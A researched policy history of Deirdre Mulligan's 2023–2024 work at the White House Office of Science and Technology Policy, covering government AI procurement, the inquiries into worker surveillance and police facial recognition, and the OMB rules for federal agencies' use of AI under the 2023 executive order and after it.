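# Deirdre Mulligan's AI policy work at the White House (2023–2024) and the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology

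## The White House post and the ideas Mulligan brought to it

Deirdre Mulligan is a lawyer and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. She is also a faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology (BCLT), a research and teaching center at the university's law school. In February 2023 she took leave from Berkeley to join the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where she worked into 2024. For most of that time she was Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer and led the office's technology team while the Biden administration wrote its 2023 executive order on AI and began to carry it out. Her research concerns how law and technical design protect, or fail to protect, values such as privacy and fairness. Four years before she joined OSTP, she co-wrote a long article on what goes wrong when governments buy machine-learning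 systems.

### What the office can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give presidents a permanent source of scientific advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). In her *Remarks of Deirdre Mulligan at the State of the Net Conference* (2024), Mulligan described the office's two jobs as advising the president and senior White House staff and coordinating technology policy across the federal government. Neither job gives OSTP a general power to order agencies to act. Binding instructions come from the president, through executive orders, or from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), though OSTP staff can help shape them.

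There are narrow exceptions. For example, Congress has told OSTP to standardize what researchers must disclose about conflicts of interest when they apply for federal grants. The Congressional Research Service also lists less visible functions, such as passing the president's priorities to agency heads and helping settle disputes between agencies whose responsibilities overlap. The public can request OSTP's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the White House's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) lists a FOIA specialist.

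President Obama created the position of US Chief Technology Officer in 2009, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. By statute, the president may give the title to one of OSTP's associate directors, who need Senate confirmation. Biden nominated no one, and OSTP's director instead created the post of principal deputy, which needs no Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service judged that the principal deputy seemed to do some of what Congress had wanted from a chief technology officer, but warned that officials without Senate confirmation sometimes carry less weight in dealings between agencies. In May 2023, the government's own AI advisory committee urged Biden to fill the top job to provide consistent leadership on AI.

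So Mulligan ran the team without the standing that the full title would have given her. A January 2025 White House memorandum on who takes over if OSTP's director cannot serve gives some idea of the post's rank. It lists the principal deputy with the deputy directors, after any associate director and the chief of staff. The White House filled the top post in December 2025 with Ethan Klein, as Collins (2025) reported in *White House Names Former OSTP Adviser Ethan Klein as US Chief Technology*.

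The third body is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office (NAIIO), which the first Trump administration launched in January 2021 under that year's defense authorization act. It is also a coordinating body. FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy* lists its tasks as increasing research investment, improving access to computing and data, setting technical standards, building a workforce and working with allies.

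### Dates and titles

Mulligan started in February 2023 as deputy chief technology officer for policy. She replaced Lynne Parker, who, according to MeriTalk, had left in August 2022. Federal News Network reported that Parker had also directed NAIIO, but Mulligan became only its principal adviser.

Alexander Macgillivray, a former Google and Twitter lawyer, left his post as principal deputy U.S. chief technology officer on June 8, 2023, according to MeriTalk's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Macgillivray Steps Down*. Mulligan succeeded him. Axios reported from an internal email that her three deputies by August were Denice Ross, Wade Shen and Austin Bonner, who took Mulligan's old policy job.

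Mulligan most likely became director of NAIIO when Shen left the post, between October 2023 and June 2024, and held it alongside her main job. Two biographies, Data & Society's *Deirdre Mulligan* and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Deirdre K. Mulligan*, list her as a former director of the office, but neither dates the appointment. The White House staff list has Shen as director on October 2, 2023, and Mulligan only as principal deputy chief technology officer. A short biography from March 5, 2024 still gives Mulligan only that title, though this is weak evidence because short biographies often drop titles. By June 2024 the White House was describing Shen as a director at ARPA-H, the federal agency for ambitious health research.

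Both titles then went to Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, she held both posts until January 2025 and led the implementation of the AI executive order. Mulligan therefore left between March and the end of 2024, though her biographies don't give the exact month. Some of the technology team's work in the administration's last months was Kornbluh's rather than Mulligan's.

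### Before the White House

Mulligan studied at Smith College and Georgetown's law school. She became interested in technology in the early 1990s while interning in the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office. Soon after law school she helped start the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that worked with computer scientists on online civil liberties, and served as its staff counsel. She then moved to Berkeley as a clinical professor of law and the first director of the Samuelson Law, Technology and Public Policy Clinic, and later joined the School of Information. By early 2024 she had, by her own count, been a Berkeley professor for 23 years.

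In October 2022, OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should respect data privacy, people should get notice and an explanation, and people should be able to turn to a human instead. Mulligan arrived four months later, so she had no official part in it. But in the statement FedScoop printed with her appointment, she said she wanted to use her research to advance the Blueprint's "privacy and equity priorities".

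### Buying software as a way of making policy

Mulligan wrote *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the article most relevant to her White House work, with Kenneth Bamberger, a Berkeley law professor and another of BCLT's faculty directors. The article opens with the case of Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who objected to the state's use of COMPAS in his sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. One question in the case was how the program used gender. In 2017 the U.S. Solicitor General's office conceded that using gender in this way raised a serious constitutional question, but it advised the Supreme Court not to take the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it.

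Mulligan and Bamberger saw that lack of clarity as itself the problem. The case had reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court without any court establishing how the program used gender. They found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about this use, and all the evidence suggested that Wisconsin had left the matter to the company that sold the software.

They first argue that nobody can build a machine-learning system without making choices that have no purely technical answer. They discuss five: what the system optimizes, what it predicts, which kind of model it uses, which data it learns from, and how staff interact with its output. These include smaller settings, such as how confident the system must be before it flags someone and whether its designers prefer false alarms or missed cases.

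In an invented example, a county uses software to score 1,000 defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of missing their court date, and 100 of them would in fact miss it. A cut-off of 5 flags 300 people, catching 80 of the 100 no-shows but wrongly flagging 220 people. A cut-off of 8 flags 100 people, catching 45 no-shows and wrongly flagging 55 people. The higher cut-off wrongly flags 165 fewer people but misses 35 more no-shows. A county that stays at 5 has therefore decided that catching one more no-show is worth wrongly flagging nearly five people (165 ÷ 35 ≈ 4.7). If a flag means time in jail, this is a political decision that more data cannot settle. Yet the cut-off may be a default setting that the official who signs the contract never sees.

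The gender question in the Loomis case is similar. Wisconsin said it ran one assessment for everybody but compared each offender with a reference group of the same gender. A man and a woman with identical answers can therefore get different scores, and somebody has to decide whether they should.

Ordinary purchasing hides such decisions because procurement rules are designed to control price, protect competition and treat bidders fairly. In general, only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Federal law also exempts contracts from the requirement that agencies publish proposed rules and take comments on them. So the agency adopts the vendor's choice of cut-off without public comment, stated reasons or a record for a court to review. Mulligan and Bamberger cite earlier open-records requests by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies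 in 23 states were using. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could provide both the algorithm and real detail about how its developers had made it. Most had no record even of what problem the model was meant to solve.

An agency that makes a policy choice by regulation has to give reasons, and a court can strike down the result as "arbitrary and capricious". Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency should not escape that duty by putting the choice into software. The argument is even stronger for systems that keep learning after delivery, because the policy can then change without anyone at the agency changing it.

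They ask for this treatment only where a design choice limits the agency's later choices or picks between ways of carrying out a law that serve different values. In those cases they want shared centers of technical expertise that many agencies can draw on, modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F, two teams of technologists that the Obama administration set up inside government. They want impact assessments and public involvement, both in setting the agenda and in looking at particular systems. They also want what they call contestable design, meaning software that shows its users the value-laden settings and gives staff ways to question and adjust them. The proposal is weakest on how to decide which choices qualify. Nearly any setting in a program that affects people can look like a choice of values, and applying a process as heavy as rulemaking to all of them would be slow.

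### How seven cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) provide a test of the factual half of this argument in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from information technology or innovation departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They then compared the interviews with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. They found participants through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities and excludes vendors and residents. The study is good evidence of how AI procurement works in such cities, though its sample makes it poor evidence of how common any practice is.

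The interviews support Mulligan and Bamberger on secrecy. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to describe their training data or to report accuracy separately for different demographic groups. Cities had to sign a contract before they could access the system, and they seldom renegotiated it afterwards. Cities were also short of expertise. A privacy manager described asking vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits its data, and then having no way to tell whether the answer was good. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false information.

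But most of the AI in these cities had not come through formal purchasing. Employees bought it with government payment cards for less than the price that triggers a competitive process, used free versions, accepted it as a donation, or joined a contract that another government had already signed. The price thresholds exist because cities treat cost as a stand-in for risk. That makes some sense for school buses, but very little for a free transcription tool that sends residents' information to its maker. A reform that adds good questions to the formal bidding process would miss most of these systems. In one city, staff felt confident they would notice new AI because a central purchasing system covered everything. That counts against blaming procurement itself, since much of the trouble came from AI that bypassed the formal process.

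The interviews also suggest that expert reviewers need the authority to stop a purchase. One IT director, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, turned down a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere could see the same faults but had no power to stop the sale, so it went ahead. Johnson and colleagues doubt that governments can discipline vendors through buying power alone, and raise direct regulation as an alternative. These findings do not bear on the legal half of Mulligan and Bamberger's case, because the federal rules on arbitrary agency action do not apply to city governments.

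Grants leave another gap, because a federal agency can pay for policy choices that appear in none of its own contracts. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 federal funding notices from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defense and intelligence agencies. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it, but only nine grant programs that set any criteria or conditions specific to AI. In their example, public housing officials bought security cameras with federal anti-crime money, and some then used facial recognition to track their own tenants. This broke no rule of the grant, and the housing department could only ban automated surveillance in later rounds.

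### Inferences, and when to leave technology out

Mulligan returned to some of these themes while in office, in a March 5, 2024 interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2024). Asked for an emerging problem in technology law, she chose a privacy harm in which a company may work out something sensitive about a person who has disclosed nothing, using data that other people have supplied. For example, someone may never mention his religion, but his friends' posts and locations may let a model guess it. Refusing every consent form would not make the guess less accurate. She therefore thought that older privacy rules, which rest on each individual's control over personal data and right to fair procedure, could not fully deal with the new risks. She also saw consequences for free expression, freedom of association and protection from discrimination. She did not propose a remedy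 in the interview, and a rule would be hard to write because the friends have a right to talk about their own lives.

She also said the core mission of the technologists on her team was to bring technical and data expertise into the highest levels of policymaking, which included telling colleagues when technology "can't" contribute to solving a problem. She encouraged technologists to spend a sabbatical or fellowship in government. Her advice fits what Johnson and colleagues were hearing from city employees in the same months, which was that staff in cities with little expertise of their own got much of what they believed about AI from vendors' sales demonstrations.

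## Two inquiries: monitoring of workers and police use of facial recognition

On May 1, 2023, about three months after Mulligan joined OSTP, she and Jenny Yang of the White House Domestic Policy Council announced an inquiry into how employers use automated tools to watch and manage workers. It was a request for information, a public notice in which an agency asks for evidence and opinions before deciding what to do. OSTP was also helping to lead an older inquiry into police use of facial recognition, which Mulligan described in a speech in February 2024.

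### What OSTP asked about monitoring at work

In *Hearing from the American People*, Mulligan and Yang described nurses who had to wear radio badges that tracked where they were and which patients or colleagues were nearby. Other employers logged office workers' mouse and keyboard activity, or used scanners to time warehouse packers. OSTP's full notice, *Request for Information; Automated Worker Surveillance and Management* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register two days later and added less familiar cases, such as lawyers whose computer cameras checked whether their eyes were on the screen.

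Mulligan and Yang accepted that these tools sometimes help workers as well as employers. But they warned that constant measurement can push people to work unsafely fast, and that monitoring conversations can deter workers from organizing a union. Employers who tie the data to pay, discipline or promotion may also end up discriminating. The full notice also warned that monitoring might expose a disability a worker had kept private and that employers might use the technology to hold down wages illegally.

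They offered little evidence, and that was partly why they were asking for more. Mulligan and Yang cited a 2022 New York Times investigation, which found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked individual workers' productivity. OSTP's *Request for Information* (2023), the notice that later extended the deadline, also cited private research suggesting that the share of large employers tracking staff automatically may have doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. The two figures show that monitoring is common at large companies, but they don't measure how often it harms anyone. For the risks to workers, the notice cited reports from UC Berkeley's Labor Center, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the group Mulligan had helped to start.

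OSTP asked workers whether their employer had told them about the monitoring, used it during a union drive or relied on it to discipline them. It asked employers why they had adopted a system, whether workers could opt out and whether the company sold or shared the data. It asked vendors how anyone checked that their products worked. OSTP also asked whether federal agencies should protect workers through contracts and grants as well as regulation. That question resembles Mulligan's academic argument about purchasing, though the notice lists no author and its contact was her colleague Alan Mislove.

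OSTP moved the deadline from June 15 to June 29, but the official notice of the change came out on June 20, after the original deadline had passed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments Automated Worker Surveillance OSTP Final* (2023) that business groups had asked for 60 more days and got 14.

### The replies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed the 217 comments in *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). They came from 211 people and organizations, including 91 workers, 12 unions, 10 trade associations and eight technology developers. Privacy was the most common concern, raised by 87. Forty-nine said monitoring could make work more dangerous, and 15 said it could make work safer. Sixteen thought monitoring raised productivity, nine thought it lowered productivity, and 31 doubted that the tools measured productivity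 properly. One researcher described workers jiggling a mouse so the software would count them as busy.

People who dislike being watched have more reason to write in, so these counts are poor evidence of how common any problem is. The responses are more useful as examples of what can go wrong. One call center agent described taking medical leave because of stress from sales monitoring.

The HR Policy Association (2023), which represents nearly 400 large employers, gave a different account. In a survey of its members that June, most respondents said they gave employees notice of monitoring and did not use the data for employment decisions. The association's letter does not give the number of respondents or any percentages, and the companies were describing their own conduct. The association also wrote that OSTP had claimed otherwise about notice, but the footnote meant to support this still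 contains the drafting reminder "Quote the relevant text."

The association's better arguments concerned safety and existing law. Hospitals use automated tracking to keep controlled drugs from going missing, and delivery companies use it to discourage dangerous driving. Discrimination and labor laws already cover these systems, so the association wanted any new guidelines to go no further than those laws. It also quoted a 2010 article in which Kenneth Bamberger, Mulligan's co-author, argued that large companies cannot meet modern regulatory demands without computerized monitoring.

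Data & Society, a research institute that lists Mulligan as an advisor, drew the opposite conclusion from existing law in its *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information* (2023). It agreed that current statutes cover many of the harms but argued that agencies were not using them enough. For instance, it asked the Labor Department to say whether the time ride-hailing drivers spend waiting for a job with the app open, which may be unpaid, counts as working time. It also asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to look at customer ratings, because a company that dismisses drivers for low ratings may be acting on its customers' racial bias.

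The government itself required some of the monitoring. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, requires home care workers to log their visits electronically. In Data & Society's interviews, workers said the tracking made them feel under suspicion, and small mistakes in using the app often delayed or reduced their pay.

The critics of monitoring disagreed about the remedy. Dincer, Crawford and Schultz (2023), in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*, wanted employers to treat data about workers as carefully as hospitals treat health records. They quoted *Privacy on the Ground*, a 2015 book by Mulligan and Bamberger, to support privacy rules based on what people expect to happen to their data. But Data & Society pointed out that limits on workers' data would leave much automated management untouched. A shop's scheduling software, for example,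 can cut a cashier's hours using only customer traffic and the weather forecast. OSTP had no power to impose such rules on private employers.

### What followed for workers

OSTP published responses to its request in 2024 but had removed them from its website by July 2025, according to GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025). GAO's 2024 analysis was therefore the main official account of what the public had said.

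GAO's second report also gives a better test of Mulligan and Yang's warnings, because GAO staff reviewed 122 studies that met their quality standards. Thirteen found that digital monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, and four found that it increased the risk. Both results can be right, because the first group includes studies of wristbands that detect unsafe movements on construction sites, while monitoring is dangerous mainly when employers use it to measure speed and push people to work faster. Eight studies linked constant monitoring to worse mental health. The warning about disability has less research behind it, because GAO found no study of adequate quality on how monitoring affects disabled workers' job prospects.

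In October 2024 the Labor Department published best practices for employers who monitor staff with AI. It advised employers to have a human oversee the tools, tell workers what data is collected, let workers correct errors, and make sure the tools don't unfairly harm any group. GAO does not link this document to OSTP's inquiry, so any claim that the inquiry influenced it is speculation. The department had removed the document from its website by January 2025, and officials told GAO in June that they were reviewing all their online material against the new administration's priorities.

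Other agencies also withdrew advice on the subject:

| Agency | What it issued | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Labor Relations Board's general counsel | October 2022 memo on monitoring that interferes with union organizing | Rescinded February 2025 |
| EEOC | 2022 advice on disability law and hiring or management algorithms | Off its website while officials review it |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | October 2024 guidance applying credit-reporting law to surveillance-based scores of workers | Rescinded May 2025 |

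The underlying laws did not change, and workers can still complain to the EEOC, the labor board or the federal workplace safety agency. But these agencies told GAO that they do not track which complaints involve digital monitoring, so nobody can tell from their records whether enforcement has risen or fallen.

### The policing order and the National Academies study

A police facial recognition search usually starts with a photo of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software compares the face with photos in a database and returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. If the person isn't in the database, the top candidate is an innocent person who looks similar.

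On May 25, 2022, nine months before Mulligan joined OSTP, President Biden signed Executive Order 14074 on policing. In section 13(e), he directed the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and OSTP's director to lead a joint review of how police use facial recognition, other biometric technologies and predictive algorithms. Biometric technologies identify people by physical or behavioral traits, such as fingerprints or DNA. Predictive algorithms include software that forecasts where crime will happen. The three officials had to consider privacy, civil rights and unequal treatment, and recommend best practices.

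The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, studied facial recognition to support this work and reported in January 2024. According to a news summary, *Proactive Approach From White House, NIST Needed For Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the committee found that systems developed with too much data from white people can produce unfair results. It called for a new executive order with guidelines for federal agencies. It also suggested that Congress consider restricting the storage of face images, requiring training and certification for the people who run the systems, and passing a federal privacy law.

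Mulligan discussed the subject in her State of the Net speech on February 12, 2024. According to the transcript, *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan* (2024), she and her team were working on the review with the Homeland Security and Justice departments. She said the study had raised significant concerns about equity, privacy and civil liberties, and that these were matters for both developers and users of the technology. The plan was to recommend guidelines for federal agencies, state, local and tribal police, and vendors. She mentioned both facial recognition and predictive algorithms.

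Advocacy groups were pressing the two departments at the same time. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024) argued that more than a dozen states and cities had set meaningful limits while federal agencies still lacked critical safeguards. This was somewhat overstated, since Homeland Security had issued a directive in September 2023 that required bias testing and barred its staff from taking enforcement action on a face match alone, according to ID Tech Wire's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025). The Justice Department followed with an interim policy in December. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *Overview of EPIC's Comments to DOJ and DHS*, was more distrustful, citing what she called both departments' long pattern of misusing surveillance tools. She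 also expected the guidance to cover predictive policing and social media monitoring.

### The joint report

The review ended with the *Biometric Technology Report*, which DHS, DOJ and OSTP published in December 2024, probably after Mulligan had left. Janice Kephart, a DHS official and former counsel to the 9/11 Commission, was the main drafter. In Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*, she describes OSTP's contribution as "oversight and input", so it is hard to credit any particular passage to Mulligan or her team.

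The agencies recommended 18 best practices for facial recognition. The most important is that police should treat a match only as a lead, never as the sole basis for identifying someone or establishing probable cause, the level of evidence needed for an arrest. Officers should review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. Departments should keep detailed logs, train users and obtain test results for the exact version of the software they buy.

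The agencies also recommended that departments set a minimum similarity score, below which the system returns no candidate. Choosing that score involves the same trade-off as choosing the cut-off in Mulligan and Bamberger's risk-score example. The agencies gave no number and left the choice to each department. They asked departments to publish their criteria for using the technology, but only "whenever possible", a qualification that appears in four of the 18 recommendations.

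The joint report leaves out predictive algorithms almost entirely. Its preface quotes the order's instructions but replaces the mention of these algorithms with an ellipsis, and its chapters cover faces, fingerprints, irises and DNA. The agencies may have left the subject to a separate Justice Department review of AI in criminal justice, which Biden had ordered in the 2023 AI executive order. Even so, the joint report covers less than Mulligan had described in February.

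President Trump revoked the policing order on January 20, 2025. The Justice Department now keeps the report online as archived content, with a warning that it may be out of date. The department has an interim policy on facial recognition, but the final version was on hold, according to an update from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to GAO (2021), an earlier review of federal police agencies.

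### Evidence, advice and rules

The worker inquiry mainly produced evidence. OSTP said in its notice that the replies would not commit it to anything, and no executive order required it to publish recommendations. The policing inquiry produced advice because Biden's order required it and named the officials responsible, though they took 31 months. Neither inquiry created a binding rule. The firmest limits on federal officers were the two departments' own 2023 policies, which came before the joint report.

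One of the 18 recommendations could have led to enforceable conditions. The agencies proposed that federal grants for police facial recognition carry testing requirements and, where appropriate, require recipients to follow OMB's 2024 rules on government AI. A police department that ignored the conditions could have lost its funding, which would have closed part of the gap in grant rules that Bateyko and Levy later documented. But each grant-making agency would have had to write the conditions itself, and the report came out only weeks before the administration ended.

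## The 2023 AI executive order and the rules for government use of AI

Unlike the two inquiries, the AI executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, led to binding rules, including detailed ones for federal agencies' own use of AI. The order, which Congress printed as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should encourage innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own use of AI and lead internationally. Biden also used emergency economic powers to require records of foreign customers who rent American cloud computing, including those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. He also commissioned a national security memorandum and directed OMB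 to write rules for agencies.

### Mulligan's account of the order

In her State of the Net speech on February 12, 2024, Mulligan said the administration was "hitting it out of the park" on technology. She offered this view both as an official and as someone with 30 years in the field, but she was judging her own employer. She also described a phone call from someone who had attended a White House briefing and thought the order might be the most sweeping thing any government had done for civil rights in technology. The order was less than four months old, so there was little evidence of results to support either opinion.

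Her civil rights examples were more specific. At the same conference a year earlier, her predecessor Alexander Macgillivray had spoken of algorithms that denied Black Americans life-saving care and AI that unfairly rejected women's job applications. Mulligan said Biden had told the health department to write a strategic plan that dealt with discrimination by health care algorithms. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had published advice for employers and made AI in hiring an enforcement priority. She also wanted agencies' civil rights officers to help decide how algorithms were designed and used. These were all early steps, and the health department had not yet written its plan.

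She said none of this would be possible without more AI specialists in government. The administration had started an "AI Talent Search", and its personnel office was making it easier to hire data scientists quickly. Mulligan wanted these specialists involved in deciding how agencies would use a technology as well as in installing it. Her 2019 article with Bamberger had made a similar case for expertise inside government.

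Her third subject was the privacy impact assessment, a written review of how a government system handles personal data. She thought agencies needed to update these reviews for AI and urged the audience to send OMB suggestions by April 1. The order warns that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive information about people, the harm she described to the ACM three weeks later, but this resemblance does not establish that she wrote the passage.

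Mulligan also praised OMB's draft rules on government AI, which she said would cover uses from facial recognition to the distribution of life-saving benefits. She liked that agencies would have to test systems in real conditions rather than rely on "lab de-biasing". She often said "we" when describing the administration's work, but did not say which parts of the order or the draft her team had written.

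### What OMB required of agencies

OMB received 208 written comments on the draft, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final rules on March 28, 2024, as memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), names OSTP as a partner in coordinating the work across agencies.

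OMB gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would advise the agency's head and oversee compliance. Large agencies also had to set up a board of senior officials. Within 180 days, every agency that used AI had to publish a plan for following the rules. Every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community had to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and mark the ones that could affect people's rights or safety.

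Only AI uses labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting needed safeguards, so a spelling checker would not need them. OMB called AI rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. AI was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable government assets.

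OMB also listed purposes it presumed would qualify, such as police facial recognition, hiring and decisions about benefits. The list included monitoring an agency's own employees and timing their tasks, practices that Mulligan and Yang had asked private employers about. A chief AI officer could overrule the presumption for a particular system, but had to document a risk assessment, tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

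Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could also waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the safeguards, and the memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems.

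### One benefits tool under the 2024 rules

Suppose a federal agency buys software that scores applications for a disability payment, and staff reject most applicants with low scores. The agency would list the software in its inventory and treat it as rights-impacting, because it affects access to a government benefit.

The agency would then have to write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, the expected benefit (such as shorter waits), the people it might harm and the quality of its data. If the vendor refused to hand over the training data, the agency would need a description of it detailed enough to complete the assessment. OMB also advised agencies to check that what a model predicts is a good measure of what they want. For instance, if the vendor had trained this software to predict which applications officials rejected in the past, it would learn to repeat their mistakes.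 Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to notice this kind of hidden policy choice before they bought anything.

The agency would next test the software in realistic conditions. If it could not see inside the model, it could feed in sample applications and study the scores. Suppose it tested applications from 2,000 people who qualified for the payment, half of them over 60, and the software wrongly rated 30 of the 1,000 younger applicants and 90 of the 1,000 older ones as ineligible. The overall error rate would be 6%, but older applicants would be three times as likely to be wrongly rated ineligible. Under M-24-10, the agency had to look for such gaps, reduce those that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the software for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

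Someone who had not helped develop the system would review the assessment and the test results. The agency would also have to consult people the software affects, perhaps through disability groups. Once the software was in use, the agency would monitor it, repeat the real-world testing at least once a year, and train staff not to trust the score too readily. It would have to tell rejected applicants that AI had played a part in the decision and how to contact the agency. Where practicable, it would let applicants appeal to a human and opt out of the software.

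OMB left some gaps in these duties. Agencies did not have to let people opt out of AI used only to detect fraud, so the agency could drop the opt-out if it used the software only to flag suspicious applications, even though a false flag might still delay a payment. OMB also did not specifically require agencies to explain where they set a score's cut-off, which is the central choice in Mulligan and Bamberger's risk-score example.

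Programs that states run with federal money, such as Medicaid, were a larger gap. OMB encouraged federal agencies to consider the same safeguards when setting grant conditions but did not require them to. The memorandum also created no rights for the public, so a rejected applicant could not sue simply because the agency had skipped a test.

M-24-10's advice on buying AI was mostly optional. OMB recommended that agencies ask where training data came from, check vendors' claims themselves and avoid depending on a single supplier. Later in 2024, OMB issued a purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, to align contracts with these rules.

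### The national security memorandum

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the national security memorandum that his order had called for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt powerful AI with safeguards. It also made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have the government test their most advanced models. Berkeley News has credited Mulligan in general terms with contributing to the administration's work while at OSTP, but that doesn't connect her to any particular provision.

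A companion framework contained the more detailed rules. According to *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the framework banned some uses, required extra scrutiny for high-impact ones and set separate rules for AI that affects federal staff. It applied to both existing and new AI systems.

The bans could be criticized as narrow. One barred agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, so it might not cover an agency that could cite a second reason. But one expert in a collection of reactions from Just Security, an online law and policy journal, thought the documents went well beyond what the law strictly required. She liked that their high-impact category resembled OMB's, but found it hard not to be skeptical of any promise by security agencies to use AI responsibly.

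### Too much bureaucracy or too little force

Trump administration officials later argued that Biden's approach had slowed the government down. In the White House (2025) announcement of replacement rules, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a growing gap in agencies' adoption of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on national security accused NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors, but gave no examples of either.

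The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made a more specific version of the complaint. It found that agencies and vendors could struggle to work through AI guidance on top of the existing purchasing rules, particularly when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. Delay could also harm applicants. If the disability software were more accurate than the staff it assisted, every month of extra testing would leave some of them with worse decisions.

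But the heaviest duties in M-24-10 applied only to the two high-stakes categories, and OMB allowed waivers when a requirement seriously obstructed critical work. OMB also told agencies to remove barriers to using AI, such as shortages of computing power and skilled staff. The Trump administration's OMB later kept most of the basic checks, which suggests that much of the process was worth the time.

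Other critics wanted stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, welcomed NSM-25 as progress in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), but called for the government to move from voluntary commitments to "compulsory requirements for safe AI". This criticism applies to much of Biden's program, since companies could decline the testing that NSM-25 offered and agencies could grant themselves waivers from M-24-10.

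Biden's defenders could reply that a president cannot pass laws. Mulligan said that Biden had told officials to "pull every lever" they had, and that she thought they had done so. This is a better answer to the criticism that the administration was timid than to the criticism that its rules were weak, because rules that rest on a president's authority can end with that president's term. The institute evidently feared this when it asked for the memorandum's provisions to become policy regardless of who won the coming election.

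### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order. Three days later Trump signed a new order starting a review of those actions. M-24-10 therefore stayed in place until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21. OMB also replaced the purchasing memorandum with M-25-22. Lynne Parker, whom Mulligan had succeeded as deputy chief technology officer in 2023, was by then OSTP's principal deputy director and spoke for the office in the announcement of the new memoranda.

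The new rules, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merge the two categories into one, called high-impact AI. The main duties compare as follows:

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief AI officer | Every agency | Every agency |
| Public inventory | Yearly, with some exemptions | Yearly, with some exemptions |
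| When a listed use is presumed to need safeguards | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Impact assessment and independent review | Before use | Before use, with a cost analysis and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | In real-world conditions | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty |
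| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | No general duty |
| Human review or appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
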